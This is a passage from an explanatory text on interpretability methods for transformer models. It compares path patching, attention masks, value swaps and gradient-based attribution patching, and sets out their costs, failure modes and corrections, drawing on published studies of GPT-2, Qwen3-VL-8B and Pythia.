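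$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path, so they give each appearance its own copy:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the experimenter replaces only $x_3$ with the other input. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter for this pair of inputs.

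A full hypothesis lists the paths that matter. To test it, the experimenter alters all the other paths at once and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

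Each explanation's score measured how closely the loss on each token matched the original model's, with 0 per cent meaning no better than assuming that the two induction heads don't matter. The standard account scored 28.2 per cent. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, and letting the induction heads match on several recent tokens, raised this to 55.2 per cent. Including a second behaviour, in which one of the heads repeats earlier tokens of a kind that tend to recur, whatever came before them, raised it to 73.5 per cent.

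An attention mask can show that the induction head needs to attend to a token, but it could not have tested these explanations, which differ on which earlier computations determine where the head attends.

A good score means that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them explains the output perfectly, so the method gives no reason to include the rest. Redundancy can therefore mislead experimenters who use path patching, as it can with a single knockout, but they overlook the surplus routes instead of concluding that none of the routes matters.

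### Swapping the value and keeping the weights

Between a mask and full path patching there is a simpler intervention, which changes only the value a head reads along an attention edge. With $\alpha_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ for its value and $v_j'$ for the replacement, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\,(v_j' - v_j) = m\,(v' - v)$$

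where $m$ is the attention mass on the chosen positions $S$, and $v$ and $v'$ are the weighted means of their old and new values. Masking and value zeroing fit the same formula, with the average of the remaining positions or zero in place of $v'$.

When path patching swaps in a token's value from another prompt, the attention weights stay the same, so no attention moves to other tokens. Only the difference between the two values affects the result. Swapping an attention sink that has the same value in both prompts therefore has no effect, even if the sink holds 90 per cent of the attention. Masking that sink would multiply every other weight by ten.

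### Both tools on one model

Gandikota and colleagues used masks and value swaps on the same heads of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's task was to find the letter inside a named shape in a strip of four panels. Each experiment pairs two runs that use the same four shapes in a different order, with different letters and a different question.

The image pairs were chosen so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter. If the patch carries over the first run's finished answer, the second run gives a letter that appears only in the first image. If it carries over the location of the panel, the second run gives the letter at that location in its own image. A knockout can show that the model no longer answers correctly, but this design also shows what information the patched state contained.

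At the word that names the shape, 16 attention heads find the matching panel and write its location into the residual stream. Another 16, which the researchers call relay heads, bring the location to the colon where the model answers. Blocking the relay heads from reading the text left only 7.8 per cent of answers intact, but that knockout doesn't show what they read there.

Gandikota and colleagues made a version of the second run in which only the outputs of the first 16 heads at the shape word came from the first run. They then let the relay heads of an unaltered second run read values from this version. The answer changed to the first run's location in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they instead kept the altered location at the shape word but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases. Together, these results show that the location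 affects the answer almost entirely through the relay heads.

The 89.0 per cent probably includes the effect of values at the later tokens, although Gandikota and colleagues' main account attributes it to values at the shape word alone. Swapping in the first run's own values at the shape word alone changed the answer in only 47.3 per cent of cases. Swapping them at the later tokens as well raised this to 87.5 per cent.

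The knockouts explain why those tokens matter:

| What cannot read the shape word | Answers intact |
|---|---|
| the colon | 99.7% |
| the tokens between the shape word and the colon | 90.6% |
| all later tokens | 25.3% |

Neither of the first two cuts does much alone, but together they bring accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four panels at random. The value swap shows that the colon uses the shape word directly. Changing only what the relay heads read at that word redirected almost half the answers, even though the tokens in between still held the original location. An experimenter might conclude the opposite from the first row.

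Blocking the relay heads leaves accuracy at 7.8 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing a panel. Losing the location can't explain this by itself. The mask covered all the text these heads could attend to, and several of the heads are in much later layers, so the mask probably disrupted something else as well.

Patching can also make heads look more essential than they are. Copying the outputs of the 16 heads at the shape word moved the answer to the other location in 85.9 per cent of cases. But when the researchers blocked those heads and two related ones from attending to the image, 84.9 per cent of answers stayed the same. Blocking every head at that word reduced this to 40.4 per cent. So a small group of heads can be enough to redirect the model even when other heads can also find the panel.

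A value swap is also limited, because it can't change where a head attends. When the heads at the shape word received image values from the other run, 95.4 per cent of answers stayed the same. Swapping the queries and keys of ten heads, eight of them from this group, moved the location in 95.0 per cent of cases. The information came from which panel matched the question, so swapping only values would have missed it.

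How much of an intervention's effect comes through changes in the attention weights depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching whole states kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were held fixed, so most of that effect didn't come from changes in where heads attended. But with trained interventions, much of the unintended effect came through the attention weights at the position that produces the answer.

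### What the methods cost

A knockout takes one run per prompt for each set of blocked edges. Path patching can reuse its first two runs but needs two more for every connection. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the later head in each pair has three inputs, which makes 28,512 connections. Testing them all on a single pair of prompts takes about 57,000 runs, without counting MLPs.

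Testing every complete path quickly becomes impossible. At each of the 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives $26^{12}$ paths, about 95 quadrillion, even before counting token positions, so researchers have to choose which paths to test.

Automatic circuit discovery limits the search by working backwards from the output and removing each connection whose effect is below a threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that this still takes about five hours on an A100 GPU for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, compared with less than ten seconds for gradient methods.

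*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) speeds up path patching by first discarding heads that seem unimportant. This removed 56 per cent of the heads on average and cut the computation by 60 to 93 per cent, but it can also discard heads that matter. On the name task in GPT-2 Large, ordinary path patching found 193 heads that restored 92.6 per cent of the logit difference. The faster method found 92 of them, which restored 68.3 per cent.

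Like activation patching, path patching needs two prompts whose tokens line up, but a good pair gives useful control over what is being tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The next token was a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the number that one attention head received lowered this to 82.5 per cent, while giving the head a different number left it at 88.0. The head probably helps recognise that a number is present, and comparing two numbers correctly leaves that role out because both prompts contain one.

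### Estimates from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once. With $n$ for a component's value on the original prompt, $n'$ for its value on the other and $\mathcal{L}$ for the output measure, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{I} = (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

The gradient-based estimate takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many components there are. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The estimate also extends to connections between components, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

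The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is a poor assumption for attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher in the original prompt but 6 lower in the other prompt. The weight on the first token falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the estimated fall over this 12-point change is only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs. WISH's estimate of a knockout avoids the same error because it uses the true weights after masking.

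Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points on the line between the two prompts, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. In the example above, averaging over enough points recovers the whole change in weight.

Estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.9, the total is 0.1. A 5 per cent error in the indirect effect can shrink the estimated total to 0.005, so a component that later layers largely compensate for may seem to do nothing. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward run once per layer, each time removing the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

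Exact patching of the highest-ranked components catches overestimates, but it misses components that the gradient estimate ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to limit how large a missed effect could be. They tested their method on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. It did noticeably worse for denoising than for noising on the name task, for reasons they couldn't explain. They also expect gradients to work better for single neurons and heads than for whole layers or windows of layers.

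Newer methods combine estimates with exact runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a reliability score to find heads whose estimates are doubtful and applies a more accurate second-order correction only to those. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. This reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79 per cent. On a single prompt the reduction was at most 26 per cent, so explaining one particular answer still calls for patching the important connections exactly.
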